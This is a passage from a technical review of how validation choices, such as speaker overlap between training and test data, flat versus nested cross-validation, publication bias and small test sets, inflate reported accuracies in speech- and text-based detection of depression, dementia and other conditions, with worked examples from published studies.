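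The small gap makes sense because the model had little opportunity to learn anyone's style. The 143,497 anxiety posts came from 86,880 authors, fewer than two posts each on average. The model also used only 13 simple features, such as sentiment, punctuation and the rate of first-person pronouns, which can hardly identify one author among thousands. A language model fine-tuned on hundreds of posts from each of 50 people could behave much more like the speech models. The comparison is also incomplete. The control posts had no consistent user identifiers, so Utsa could be sure of keeping authors separate only among the anxiety posts.

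Texts can also be related because some datasets include rewritten copies of posts to increase the amount of training data. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, studied 149,195 original Reddit posts and 113,081 rewritten copies. After a random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an origin with a training record. A search for near-identical wording flagged only 29.1% of the test records, and 30.0% of the records it didn't flag were still related to the training data. The team therefore kept each post and its copies on the same side of the split, but could not check whether posts by the same person appeared in both training and test data.

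Related copies of a post in both the training and test data can greatly inflate test scores. Boulila and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hammad and Rababah divided posts into segments and oversampled them before splitting the data. When they instead split by original post and oversampled only the training data, macro F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67.

### Five ways to divide 22 patients' recordings

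Many researchers hope to monitor patients over time, which requires predicting how each person's symptoms change. Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues (2024), in *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression*, studied inpatients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, which can change symptoms within days. Two or three times a day, patients rated their depression on a short questionnaire and recorded a 10- to 20-second video about how they felt. After exclusions, 22 patients and 710 recordings remained.

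The researchers extracted 89 speech features and tried to predict each rating, which was an average on a scale from 0 to 3. They tuned four kinds of model with nested cross-validation and split the data in five different ways. The table shows the results for XGBoost and the error of a baseline that always guesses the same value.

| Split | Patients on both sides | R² | Mean absolute error | Error of the constant guess |
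|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds of whole patients | None | −0.093 | 0.455 | 0.499 |
| One patient left out at a time | None | −3.568 | 0.550 | 0.557 |
| First half by calendar date, then second half | 3 of 22 | 0.084 | 0.442 | 0.491 |
| Alternate recordings from each patient (odd-even) | All | 0.339 | 0.380 | 0.482 |
| Random recordings, repeated ten times | Nearly all or all | 0.289 | 0.399 | 0.488 |

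When all of a patient's data stayed in the same fold, R² was negative for all four kinds of model. With the odd-even split, it was 0.339 for XGBoost and slightly lower for two of the others. The researchers nested the tuning in both cases, so nesting can't explain the difference.

The chronological split is mostly another test on new patients rather than a test of monitoring, because recruitment took more than three years and most patients in the later half of the data were not in the earlier half. The R² of 0.084 was not significantly better than chance.

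The R² of −3.568 from leaving out one patient at a time is so low mainly because of how R² is calculated. With only one patient in the test set, R² compares the model's errors with the errors from guessing that patient's own average, which is not available to the model. The constant guess scored almost the same, at −3.624. Absolute errors are easier to compare. With five folds of whole patients, XGBoost's absolute error was a little lower than that of the constant guess (p = 0.03, not corrected for the number of tests), so speech may have carried a weak signal that applied across patients.

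The R² of 0.339 doesn't show that the model followed changes in mood. About 47% of the variance in the ratings came from stable differences between patients. Suppose a model recognised each patient and always predicted that patient's average rating. Patients had about 32 recordings each, 16 of them in the training half, and the error in an average of 16 ratings adds about one sixteenth to the within-patient variance. The expected R² is roughly:

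1 − 0.53 × (1 + 1/16) ≈ 0.44

A model that detected no change could therefore have scored higher than the best model in the study. The calculation is approximate, but it shows why the table's baseline, a single guess for all patients, is too weak a comparison for this split.

Hartnagel and colleagues conclude that models need tuning to the individual patient. They may be right, but a model that only recognises patients would produce the same pattern of results. Comparing the predictions with each patient's average would help distinguish the two explanations.

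### Should training data ever include the person being tested?

Saeb and colleagues argue that the split should imitate the intended use, so a model meant to diagnose new patients must be tested on people who were not in its training data. They reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 had split the data by record instead of by person. The median error was 5.6% in the studies that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person. The studies addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

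Max Little, who reviewed the paper before publication, disagreed with this advice. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the dispute in three separate contributions, including a reply from Saeb's team.

Little argues that records from one person can be similar without depending on each other. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the values of a feature clustered by person, but successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated. In Little's statistical model of such data, a random split gives the training and test sets the same distribution, as cross-validation assumes, while a participant-level split gives them different distributions. The predictive model may then do badly because it is tested on a kind of person missing from its training data. On this view,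 the two splits could give different scores because the participant-level score is too low, rather than because the random-split score is too high.

The argument holds for further recordings of the same people, but not for new patients. A new patient is missing from the training data, so the estimate should include any difficulty this causes. Saeb's team replied that, with a small group and a random split, a model could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

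Some of Little's other objections are stronger. Leaving out one person at a time gives erratic results when participants are few and differ greatly. A participant-level split also can't remove other misleading patterns. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can succeed by detecting age, however the team divides the data. Little suggests trying both splits and treating a large difference in their results as a warning that the model may be relying on participants' identities. Saeb's team agreed that even a participant-level split may not be strict enough, because developers see the test participants' data while making choices about the model.

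Gaël Varoquaux takes a middle position that resolves most of the dispute. If a model is for new patients, it should be tested on patients who are not in the training data. If it will follow a patient whose past is known, it should be trained on that patient's earlier measurements and tested on later ones. Saeb's team also accept the second case, but point out that a random split is still wrong for it because the model learns from the patient's future measurements. The odd-even split in Hartnagel and colleagues has the same problem. Nearly every test recording falls between two training recordings from the same patient, so a model can estimate a rating from the ratings before and after it.

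### Beating the patient's own average

A model for monitoring a known patient has to predict that patient's later ratings better than the patient's own earlier average does. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, propose a measure of this called user lift:

user lift = error from guessing the person's own average − error of the model

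For a yes-or-no outcome, the person's most frequent state replaces the average. A positive lift means the model predicts better than the clinic could have guessed without it. DeMasi and colleagues recommend calculating the lift for each person, reporting how it varies, and testing whether its mean is above zero.

They tried this with location data from students' and families' phones, which they used to predict stress and happiness. The data did not include speech, and the participants were not patients. Personal models, trained on one person's data alone, made far fewer errors than a guess that was the same for everyone. Compared with each person's usual state, the advantage disappeared:

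| Yes-or-no prediction | Error from guessing the person's usual state | Error of the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, 15 students | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Happiness, family study | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Stress, family study | 25.2% | 23.4% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. When the models predicted levels of stress and happiness instead, their errors were 2 to 4% larger than those from guessing each person's average. But DeMasi and colleagues had calculated each average from all of a person's days, including the day being predicted, which reduces the error of that guess by about 3% with 30 days of data, so the models weren't necessarily worse. They were probably predicting little more than each person's average.

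In some mood data, guessing each person's average explains more than 80% of the variance. Yet only about 23% of the studies in DeMasi and colleagues' literature review reported a personal baseline. One that did, *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016), compared its phone-based models with each person's mean mood and with a forecast from the previous two days' ratings. DeMasi and colleagues report that the phone-based models did no better than a naive model based on past ratings.

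Comparing a model with a forecast from a person's recent ratings matters because their average may be out of date. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* (2024) tested simple guesses on seven mobile health datasets. The user's last value was the best guess in four datasets, and the average of their past values was best in the other three. These guesses sometimes matched or beat machine-learning models with default settings. After a treatment that works within days, the latest rating would be harder for a model to beat than the patient's earlier average. The comparison should use only ratings that would be available in practice. If patients will fill in a questionnaire once a month, the last rating may be weeks old.

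To run the test, a team sorts each patient's recordings by date, trains and tunes on the earlier ones, and predicts the later ones. It has to calculate the patient's average from the earlier ratings alone. A single cut-off date for the whole study won't divide every patient's recordings this way if patients joined at different times, as in Hartnagel and colleagues' chronological split.

Hartnagel and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and adapting it as a new patient's recordings accumulate. Testing such a system requires splitting the data by both person and time. Researchers can train the general model without some patients, adapt it to each of those patients using their first two weeks of recordings, and score it on the weeks that follow. The baseline for each patient is their average rating from those first two weeks.

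## How inflated are the accuracies reported in speech-based health research?

A reader can rarely tell from one paper whether its reported accuracy is inflated, because papers seldom list every model, feature set and data split the team tried. Across many papers, though, inflation should show up as higher accuracies in smaller studies, and research on speech and dementia shows this pattern. For depression, the most direct evidence comes from auditors who checked papers and code for mistakes.

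### Accuracy falls as dementia studies get larger

Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, gathered 77 studies from three systematic reviews. The studies used speech to distinguish healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease or another cognitive impairment, not mental health conditions. From these studies, the researchers took 59 classifiers and fitted a line to their reported accuracies:

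accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 (only for impairments other than Alzheimer's)

The paper does not state which logarithm this is. It is probably the natural logarithm, because the formula then gives a believable 84% for an Alzheimer's study with 100 people. A base-10 logarithm would give 94%, which is very high for an average. A tenfold increase in sample size adds 2.3 to the natural logarithm, so it lowers the reported accuracy by about 9 percentage points, for example from 88% with 30 people to 79% with 300. The standard error of the slope puts the drop anywhere between about 4 and 14 points. (With a base-10 logarithm, the drop would be 4 points.)

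The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the slope, but the t-value of −3.61 implies about 0.0007. That would still be strong evidence of a trend if the 59 results were independent, but they probably aren't, because some papers supplied several classifiers and dementia researchers often share recordings. *The order in speech disorder* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and colleagues, 2025) lists ten later studies of Alzheimer's and speech, and at least six of them used 87 patients and 79 healthy people, evidently the same ones.

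Berisha and colleagues also added some selection of their own by using the highest accuracy when a paper reported several models. Suppose each paper compared five equally good models with a true accuracy of 80%, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5. The best score would be about 5 points too high with 50 people and 1.5 points too high with 500. This rule alone could then explain about 3 of the 9 points, even if every team had validated its models correctly. The rule is reasonable for describing what readers see, since papers usually emphasise their best model, but it makes the trend weaker evidence of mistakes by the original teams.

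The pattern also appears outside dementia research. The autism survey described earlier found it, and Berisha and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200 brain-imaging studies that found it for several conditions, including schizophrenia and major depression.

### Estimating the accuracy without the inflation

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to calculate how accurate the models in a field really are from the inflated results that teams publish. They assume that a team with n people obtains:

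accuracy = A + α·n^β + ζ/√n + noise

The learning curve, A + α·n^β, is the true average accuracy of models built with data from n people. Both α and β are negative, so the curve rises with n towards A, the accuracy with unlimited data. The term ζ/√n is the average inflation from overfitting to the test data, which includes selection bias. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of c/√n.

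A team publishes its result only if the accuracy is above a threshold γ. This represents publication bias, which raises the average further:

average published accuracy = A + α·n^β + ζ/√n + (c/√n) × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the average result before publication. φ is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z.

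One of the paper's simulations uses A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. If teams publish only results above 75%, these values give:

| People | True accuracy | Average with overfitting | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 75% | 84% |
| 100 | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| 500 | 77% | 79% | 79% |

True accuracy rises by 12 points as the sample grows, while published accuracy falls by 5.

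To apply this to real papers, Saidi and colleagues search for the constants that best reproduce the average and spread of the published accuracies. They don't know the threshold, so they estimate it from the lowest accuracies published at neighbouring sample sizes.

They checked the method on two kinds of simulated literature. In one, they generated accuracies from the equation itself for 100 teams at each sample size, discarded those below the threshold, and recovered a learning curve close to the true one. This is an easy test, because the data follow the method's assumptions. In the other, 20 simulated teams made a realistic mistake. Each team selected features on its whole dataset before splitting it 70/30, and reported its test accuracy only if it was high enough. The estimated curve was again close to the true one. But these datasets had only ten features, while speech studies often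 have hundreds or thousands.

The supplement to the paper's 2024 preprint, by Saidi and colleagues, gives the estimated value of A for seven sets of published studies:

| Data and condition | Estimated accuracy with unlimited data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, Alzheimer's | 79% | 75–83% |
| Speech, other cognitive impairment | 76% | 71–86% |
| Brain imaging, Alzheimer's | 88% | 84–96% |
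| Brain imaging, schizophrenia | 73% | 70–81% |
| Brain imaging, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 59% | 50–68% |
| Brain imaging, autism | 87% | 80–93% |
| Mixed data, autism | 72% | 65–77% |

The speech estimates come from the same three reviews as the falling line, so the two can be compared. For Alzheimer's, the line gives an average reported accuracy of 88% with 30 people and 84% with 100. If the correction is right, these are 9 and 5 points above what the models could achieve with unlimited data. A model built with only 30 or 100 people would be less accurate than that limit, so the actual inflation would be larger. For other cognitive impairments, the line falls below the estimated limit of 76% at about 70 people. Inflation is harder to see there, but an accuracy below the limit can still be higher than a model from a small study would really achieve.

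### How far to trust the correction

Saidi and colleagues compared three of their brain-imaging estimates with large studies published later. An Alzheimer's study with 85,721 samples reported 91% and a schizophrenia study with 1,100 reported 80%, both within the estimated intervals. An autism study with 1,026 reported 75%, well below the interval of 80 to 93%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that better models could improve on that result, but an equally good explanation is that their correction didn't remove all the inflation. Their estimate from the autism survey's mixed data, which also mostly concern brain imaging, is 72%, and its interval includes 75%. Two estimates for such similar literatures should not be 15 points apart. They give no large study for comparison with their speech estimates.

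The method also needs many results at each sample size to separate publication bias from true performance, and real literatures don't contain that many. Of the 31 brain-imaging studies of Alzheimer's in the supplement, 20 have a sample size that none of the others share.

The method also assumes that results below the threshold are never published. Teams sometimes do publish poor results, so Saidi and colleagues removed roughly the lowest tenth of reported accuracies as outliers. This raises the average of the remaining results but also raises the estimated threshold, which makes the correction larger. The net effect on the estimate is hard to predict.

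They acknowledge that ζ/√n describes repeated use of a test set and does not cover every kind of leakage. If a model can use a proxy for the diagnosis, a larger sample may not help at all. The formula also can't separate slow learning from overfitting when β is close to −0.5, because both terms then change with 1/√n. It could then still estimate A, but not how much of the published accuracy at a given sample size is inflation.

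The most important assumption is that true accuracy cannot fall as sample size increases. The fitting procedure allows only values of α and β for which the learning curve rises or stays level. Any decline in reported accuracy therefore counts as overfitting and publication bias, even if the prediction problem is harder in larger studies.

### An audit of 25 depression studies

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026) audited 25 studies that detected depression from audio, all from a systematic review by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*. They checked each paper and any published code for mistakes. Twenty of the studies used DAIC-WOZ, 12 had leakage or a high risk of it, and only one used more than one random seed.

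The 12 leakage verdicts rest on evidence of very different strength:

| Reason for the verdict | Studies |
|---|---|
| The same participants were in the training data and the validation or test data | 7 |
| The validation or test set was part of the training set | 1 |
| The team cut interviews into 15-second segments and probably spread them across sets | 1 |
| Training and validation errors followed suspiciously similar curves | 2 |
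| The paper was about identifying speakers | 1 |

Only the eight studies in the top two rows give a direct reason, and in one of them the overlap affected only one of the settings the team tested. Similar error curves can come from a model that has learned very little. One of the two studies with such curves reported a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 59%, which is slightly worse than guessing. A model that had recognised its speakers would probably have done better. In the paper about identifying speakers, the team tried to remove speakers' identities from the features, which is a response to the problem rather than a sign of it. Counting only the studies with direct reasons lowers the figure from 48% to 32% (8 of 25).

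A larger review found less confirmed leakage. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* reports that at least six of the 66 studies in that review (9%) had the same participants on both sides of a split. Another 16 (24%) were described too incompletely to check, so the true share in that set could be anywhere from 9% to about a third.

The 12 studies with suspected leakage had an average Youden's J of 0.57, against 0.56 for the other 13, which suggests that leakage wasn't the main reason for high scores. The eight studies with direct evidence of overlap averaged 0.61 and the rest 0.54, a small difference for such varied studies. Three of the four highest values, all above 0.85, came from studies with direct evidence of overlap, but the fourth, 0.95, came from a study in which Sha and colleagues found no evidence of leakage. They could judge only what each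 team had reported or released, so the 13 studies not under suspicion may include undetected overlap as well as selection bias, which the audit didn't count separately.

### Matching the two halves of a recording

Sha and colleagues also used a very simple method to test how far overlap could raise a score. They cut recordings of people reading the same short passage in half and summarised each half with 60 numbers, which were averaged measurements of how strong different sound frequencies were. To classify a second half, the method found the five most similar first halves in the training data and assigned the label that most of them had.

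| Condition, average of 50 runs | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people in training and test data | 65% | 42% | 68% | 0.11 |
| Same people allowed in both | 67% | 60% | 68% | 0.28 |

Accuracy hardly changed, because only about 13% of the people were depressed and the gain was in finding them.

The effect is much smaller than the 39 points that overlap added in the controlled experiment with a fine-tuned speech network. One reason is that each person had only one half-recording in the training data, so a match with the same speaker gave the correct label one vote out of five. Sha and colleagues call their design deliberately conservative. Studies that cut an interview into dozens of segments give a model many more chances to match the same speaker.

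### How much one random seed can matter

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In a study like this, it can determine which people go into the test set and a neural network's starting weights. Across the 50 seeds in the half-recording experiment, accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%. The experiment used a nearest-neighbour method, which has no starting weights, so this range reflects which people were in the training and test data.

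A score from a single seed is noisy but not too high on average if the team chooses the seed in advance and reports the result whatever it is. The score becomes biased if the team tries several seeds and reports the best, or if other teams with less lucky seeds don't publish. In the half-recording experiment, picking the best of the 50 seeds would have added 11 points to the average accuracy of 65%. Only one of 25 studies used several seeds, so most published scores are imprecise, but this isn't evidence that teams searched for lucky seeds.

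Some recent studies average results over repeated runs. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) trained a speech model 50 times in each configuration to average out the effect of starting weights. *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (2026) averaged three runs for some results and used a single run for others. As with repeated splits, the spread across these runs doesn't show how much a score would change with new participants.

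### Near-zero results in a larger clinic sample

Sha and colleagues then tried to detect depression, anxiety and loneliness in Bridge2AI, a dataset of 833 people from five specialty clinics in North America. They kept all of a speaker's recordings on the same side of every split, did no hyperparameter search, and averaged the results over 50 seeds (20 for the neural network). About 775 people had completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and 100 of them scored 10 or more.

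They picked eleven acoustic features that had looked promising in earlier research, such as pitch variability and speaking rate. The correlations with depression ranged from −0.08 to 0.07. The strongest, for speaking rate, means that depressed people spoke more slowly by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small a difference to classify individuals. The team trained three standard classifiers on these features, and a neural network on the changing sound frequencies in each recording. The table shows the average J for each:

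| Method | Depression | Anxiety | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Neural network | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.11 |

On the loneliness data, the neural network reached a J of 0.79 on its training set after ten rounds of training but did no better than guessing on new people.

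With 100 depressed people, a J of 0.08 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.18. This rules out a J close to 0.56, the average in the 25 published studies, at least for this method and these recordings, but not a weak signal. The half-recording experiment used the same dataset and had a J of 0.11 without speaker overlap.

Much more than the validation changed between the two results, so the drop from 0.56 to about zero doesn't measure inflation. The participants read a set passage or retold a story, whereas those in DAIC-WOZ talk about their lives and feelings. The researchers had no access to raw audio or free conversation, so they couldn't use pretrained speech networks. They used only eleven features and analysed no words. The clinics also recruited patients with voice and neurological disorders, which can change a voice more than depression does, so a depressed patient's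 speech may be harder to distinguish from another patient's than from a healthy person's. But recordings from several clinics and devices are closer to what a screening tool would have to handle.

Published results for models that use words are better than these, though they may be inflated too. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 studies that detected depression from spoken or written language. The pooled accuracy was 80%, but the pooled balanced accuracy, from fewer results, was 71%, equivalent to a J of 0.42.

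### Many papers, one dataset

A few shared datasets supply much of the evidence in this field. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* cites a 2026 review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for language-based depression detection came from DAIC-WOZ or a dataset derived from it. Results from the same 189 DAIC-WOZ participants are not independent, because any peculiarity of those people or their interviews affects every paper. Sha and colleagues note, for instance, that many participants were army veterans. Fisher and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling only one result per dataset.

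Sharing a test set also produces selection bias across a field. Suppose 20 teams each build a model with a true accuracy of 70% and test it once on the 47 official test participants of DAIC-WOZ. The standard error of each score is about 6.7 percentage points. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, although no team did anything wrong. If other researchers then copy the winning design, the test set results have influenced their models too, and nested cross-validation within the new study cannot undo this.

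The *Multi-Probe Audit* (Ishikawa and Duke) tested how reliable such rankings are on E-DAIC, an extended version with 56 official test participants. Ishikawa and Duke trained 96 models that differed in the type of data, how it was summarised and the algorithm. They ranked the models by cross-validation on the other 219 participants, then by score on the official test set. The top model in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the top model on the test set had come 41st in cross-validation. When they resampled the 56 test participants 4,000 times, the test-set winner kept first place only 32% of the time. A lead of a few points on this test set is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

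Parkinson's disease research offers a more extreme case. *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?* (Ge, Lueck and colleagues, 2023) describes a voice dataset with 195 recordings from only 31 people. By the end of 2021, other papers had cited it about 900 times, and ten of them reported accuracies between 93% and 99%. Ge and colleagues rebuilt three published models and tested them on this dataset and a larger one. They kept each person's recordings together in either the training or the test set, balanced the numbers of recordings from patients and healthy people, and matched the two groups by age and sex. Together, these changes reduced measured performance by up to 30%. Only the first change concerns speaker overlap, so separating speakers alone would not have removed all the inflation.

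### Which explanations fit the falling trend?

Several explanations would make reported accuracy fall as studies get larger, and nested cross-validation addresses only some of them.

| Explanation | Why accuracy would fall | Would nested cross-validation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias within a study | The winning model's luck shrinks as the sample grows | Yes, if the nesting covers every choice |
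| Publication bias | Small studies have more scattered scores, and the low ones remain unpublished | No |
| Speaker overlap | One person is harder to recognise among many | Only if both loops keep each person's data together |
| More varied people and recordings in larger studies | Prediction really is harder | No |
| Reviewers taking each paper's best model | The best score is luckier in small studies | No, because the choice comes after validation |

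Selection bias is a strong candidate for explaining the dementia trend because it produced the same trend on its own in the voice recordings described earlier. But that experiment can't show how much of the dementia trend it explains.

Publication bias can inflate reported accuracy even when every team validates correctly. Suppose every model has a true accuracy of 70% and only scores of 75% or more are published. Published accuracy would average 79% in studies of 40 people and 76% in studies of 400. Nested cross-validation would not help, because the bias comes from which results are published. Its scores also vary more than those of flat cross-validation, so selective publication can inflate them more.

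Speaker overlap is a less convincing general explanation for why reported accuracy falls as studies get larger. It can raise scores greatly in a study of any size, as long as the model can still tell the speakers apart. It would produce a strong trend mainly if small studies were more likely to split recordings at random, and none of these audits shows that they are. Overlap is also possible only when a study has several recordings or segments from each person.

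Accuracy may fall in larger studies because they include more varied people, in which case the small studies may have measured their own accuracy correctly. A model can do well on 40 patients from one clinic, recorded with one microphone, and worse on 1,000 patients from many clinics. Karlin, Henry and colleagues observe in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025) that most research on speech and depression has consisted of small studies in highly controlled settings. This makes the explanation plausible for at least part of the trend. If it is right, the corrected estimates of Saidi and colleagues are misleading, because their method treats a real decline in accuracy as bias.

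Berisha and colleagues attribute the trend to overfitting and publication bias. They are probably right, but we can't tell from their data how much each contributed. Their regression includes sample size and type of impairment, but not the validation scheme or how varied the participants were. A review could add both. If selection bias is the main cause, accuracy should fall much less steeply as sample size grows among studies that didn't use the test data to make any modeling choices. If publication bias is the main cause, the slope should be similar with or without nested validation.

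### How common is nested cross-validation?

Such an analysis would require knowing which studies used nested cross-validation, and reviews of speech and text models for mental health seldom report how many did. Broader reviews suggest that weak validation is common. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* summarises a review by Tornero-Costa and colleagues of 153 applications of machine learning in mental health, not only those using language. Only one had a low risk of bias on a standard checklist. About 37% trained models on 150 people or fewer, and 14% attempted external validation. Over 90% had problems in their analysis that raised the risk of bias, including poor control of overfitting.

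Quality ratings are far more favourable in research on psychosis risk. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (2026) rates 13 of 15 studies as high quality and describes their use of cross-validation and permutation tests as appropriate. The two reviews cover different studies and apply different criteria, so the contrast does not show that psychosis researchers validate their models better. A favourable rating also does not show whether a study used flat or nested cross-validation.

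Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, argue that leakage is widespread partly because reporting standards often fail to address it. Some quality ratings can also make evidence look stronger when accuracy is inflated by luck or leakage. Moëll and colleagues rated the evidence for each condition from 0 to 10, and gave a paper they considered high quality a 9 if its accuracy was above 90%. They gave schizophrenia an 8, based partly on a study that reported 97.68% accuracy with 56 participants.

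## When is nested cross-validation unnecessary, too noisy or too costly?

A team can reasonably skip nested cross-validation if it only needs to choose a model, not publish its accuracy, or if it has thousands of participants and can set some aside for testing. Nesting may also be impractical if each model takes hours to train. Even with nesting, the score may be less useful than the team expects, because an unbiased estimate from 100 people can easily be ten points off.

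### Choosing a model without the outer loop

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that researchers rarely need nesting just to choose an algorithm. They accept that flat cross-validation gives scores that are too high, a bias Cawley helped measure in a 2010 paper. But if it raises every algorithm's score by about the same amount, the best algorithm still ranks first.

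They tested this on 115 real datasets with 12 algorithms, randomly splitting each dataset in half six times. On one half, they ran flat five-fold cross-validation and nested cross-validation with five folds in each loop, and recorded which algorithm each scheme ranked first. They then trained both winners on that half and compared their accuracy on the other half. The two schemes picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, whereas random picks would agree 8% of the time. When the choice was only among random forests, a support vector machine and gradient boosting (the family that includes XGBoost), they agreed 71% of the time, against 33% by chance.

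To judge whether the disagreements mattered, Wainer and Cawley set an "irrelevance threshold" for each dataset. For each of the two winners, they took the gap between its nested estimate and its accuracy on the other half of the data. The threshold was roughly the smaller gap. On average, the difference in accuracy between the two winners was 0.4 percentage points below the threshold. Some policies do fail this test, such as always using random forests. But the test is lenient for small datasets, where estimates are so noisy that a real loss of several percentage points can count as irrelevant.

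The result may not carry over to speech and text models, because none of the datasets came from text classification and no algorithm had more than three hyperparameters. Even with so few, flat cross-validation moved gradient boosting, which had the most hyperparameters of the three leading algorithms, from third place in the average ranking to first. A team comparing a regression that has one penalty setting with a neural network that has a dozen settings should expect flat cross-validation to favour the network more strongly. Wainer and Cawley say that their conclusion does not apply to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another.

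The paper's advice conflicts less with nested cross-validation than its title suggests. In the nested procedure described earlier, the final model also comes from an ordinary search on everyone's data, and the outer loop only provides the score. A team therefore needs the outer loop, or some other unbiased score, only if it wants to report an accuracy.

### When a separate test set is enough

A test set that nobody touches until the model is final gives an unbiased score, whether the team chose the model with a program or by hand. Its usual weakness is that it contains too few people. For a true accuracy p and n test participants, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

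margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table shows the margins when 13% of the people are depressed, as in the US survey cited earlier, and accuracy and sensitivity are both 75%.

| People in the test set | Margin for accuracy | Depressed people in the test set | Margin for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points | 13 | ±23.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.8 points | 65 | ±10.5 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 points | 260 | ±5.3 points |

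A team with data from 10,000 social media users can train on 8,000, test on the other 2,000 and skip nested cross-validation. The measured accuracy will be within about two points of the true value, and adding the 2,000 to the training set would probably have improved the model very little. On DAIC-WOZ, the official test set has only 47 participants, so the margin of error is about 12 points. Cross-validation on all 189 participants would test four times as many people.

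In small datasets, even the margin of error is unreliable. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) drew small samples from two real datasets, one on crime rates and one on crops, and set aside 20% of each sample for testing. With samples of 50 records, ten of them for testing, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it about 35% of the time.

The bias of flat cross-validation also shrinks as the sample grows. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier simulations in which the bias was below one percentage point with 1,000 records, however many candidates were compared. Those candidates differed in true accuracy, which reduces the bias, and nobody had selected features on all the data beforehand. Selecting them that way inflates scores even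 with 1,000 people, as the null simulations showed.

### Low bias does not make a score precise

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) simulated data on which a classifier was right about 75% of the time, cross-validated the classifier, and then measured its true accuracy on 10,000 new data points. Repeating this 1,000 times showed how much the cross-validated score typically differed from the true accuracy. The paper also calculated the error bar researchers would get by treating the fold scores as independent. All the ranges in the table should cover 90% of cases; a 95% range would be about a fifth wider.

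| People | Leave-one-out: actual error | Leave-one-out: error bar from folds | 50 random splits: actual error | 50 random splits: error bar from folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 points | ±13.8 | ±15.3 points | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 points | ±7.4 | ±8.1 points | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 points | ±4.1 | ±4.1 points | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | ±2.2 | ±2.1 points | ±0.6 |

These errors arose without any tuning, so nesting would not have reduced them. They come mostly from which people happen to be in the sample, and only testing more people can reduce them. When Varoquaux replaced the classifier with a rule based on how the data had been generated, the errors were about the same size, so unstable training was not the main cause.

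Errors were no smaller in real data. In brain-imaging datasets, cross-validated accuracy differed from accuracy on a large separate set by 10 points or more in at least one case out of ten. Varoquaux also examined a public competition to predict schizophrenia from brain scans, which scored every entry on one test set of 30 people and another of 28. An entry's two scores often differed by more than 10 points.

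### Why fold scores are not independent

With 100 people and ten folds, each model trains on 90 people, and any two models share 80 of them. If the sample happens to include several depressed people who talk unusually fast, most of the ten models will learn a misleading rule about speaking rate and make similar mistakes in different folds. The ten scores therefore contain less information than ten scores from separate studies.

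Bates and colleagues split the variance of a cross-validated score from n people and K folds into three parts:

variance = a₁/n + ((n/K − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) × a₃

Here a₁ is the variance of one person's prediction error, a₂ is the covariance between the errors of two people in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between the errors of two people in different folds. The usual standard error formula includes only the a₁ term. Because a₂ and a₃ are normally positive, the resulting error bar is too short.

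In one of their simulations, with 90 people, ten folds and 1,000 features, the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate. An average correlation of about 0.02 between people's errors is enough to produce this, because each person's error can be correlated with 89 others. The 90 results then carry as much information as 34 independent ones. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of the true variance can be calculated from a single run of cross-validation, so a better formula can't fully solve the problem.

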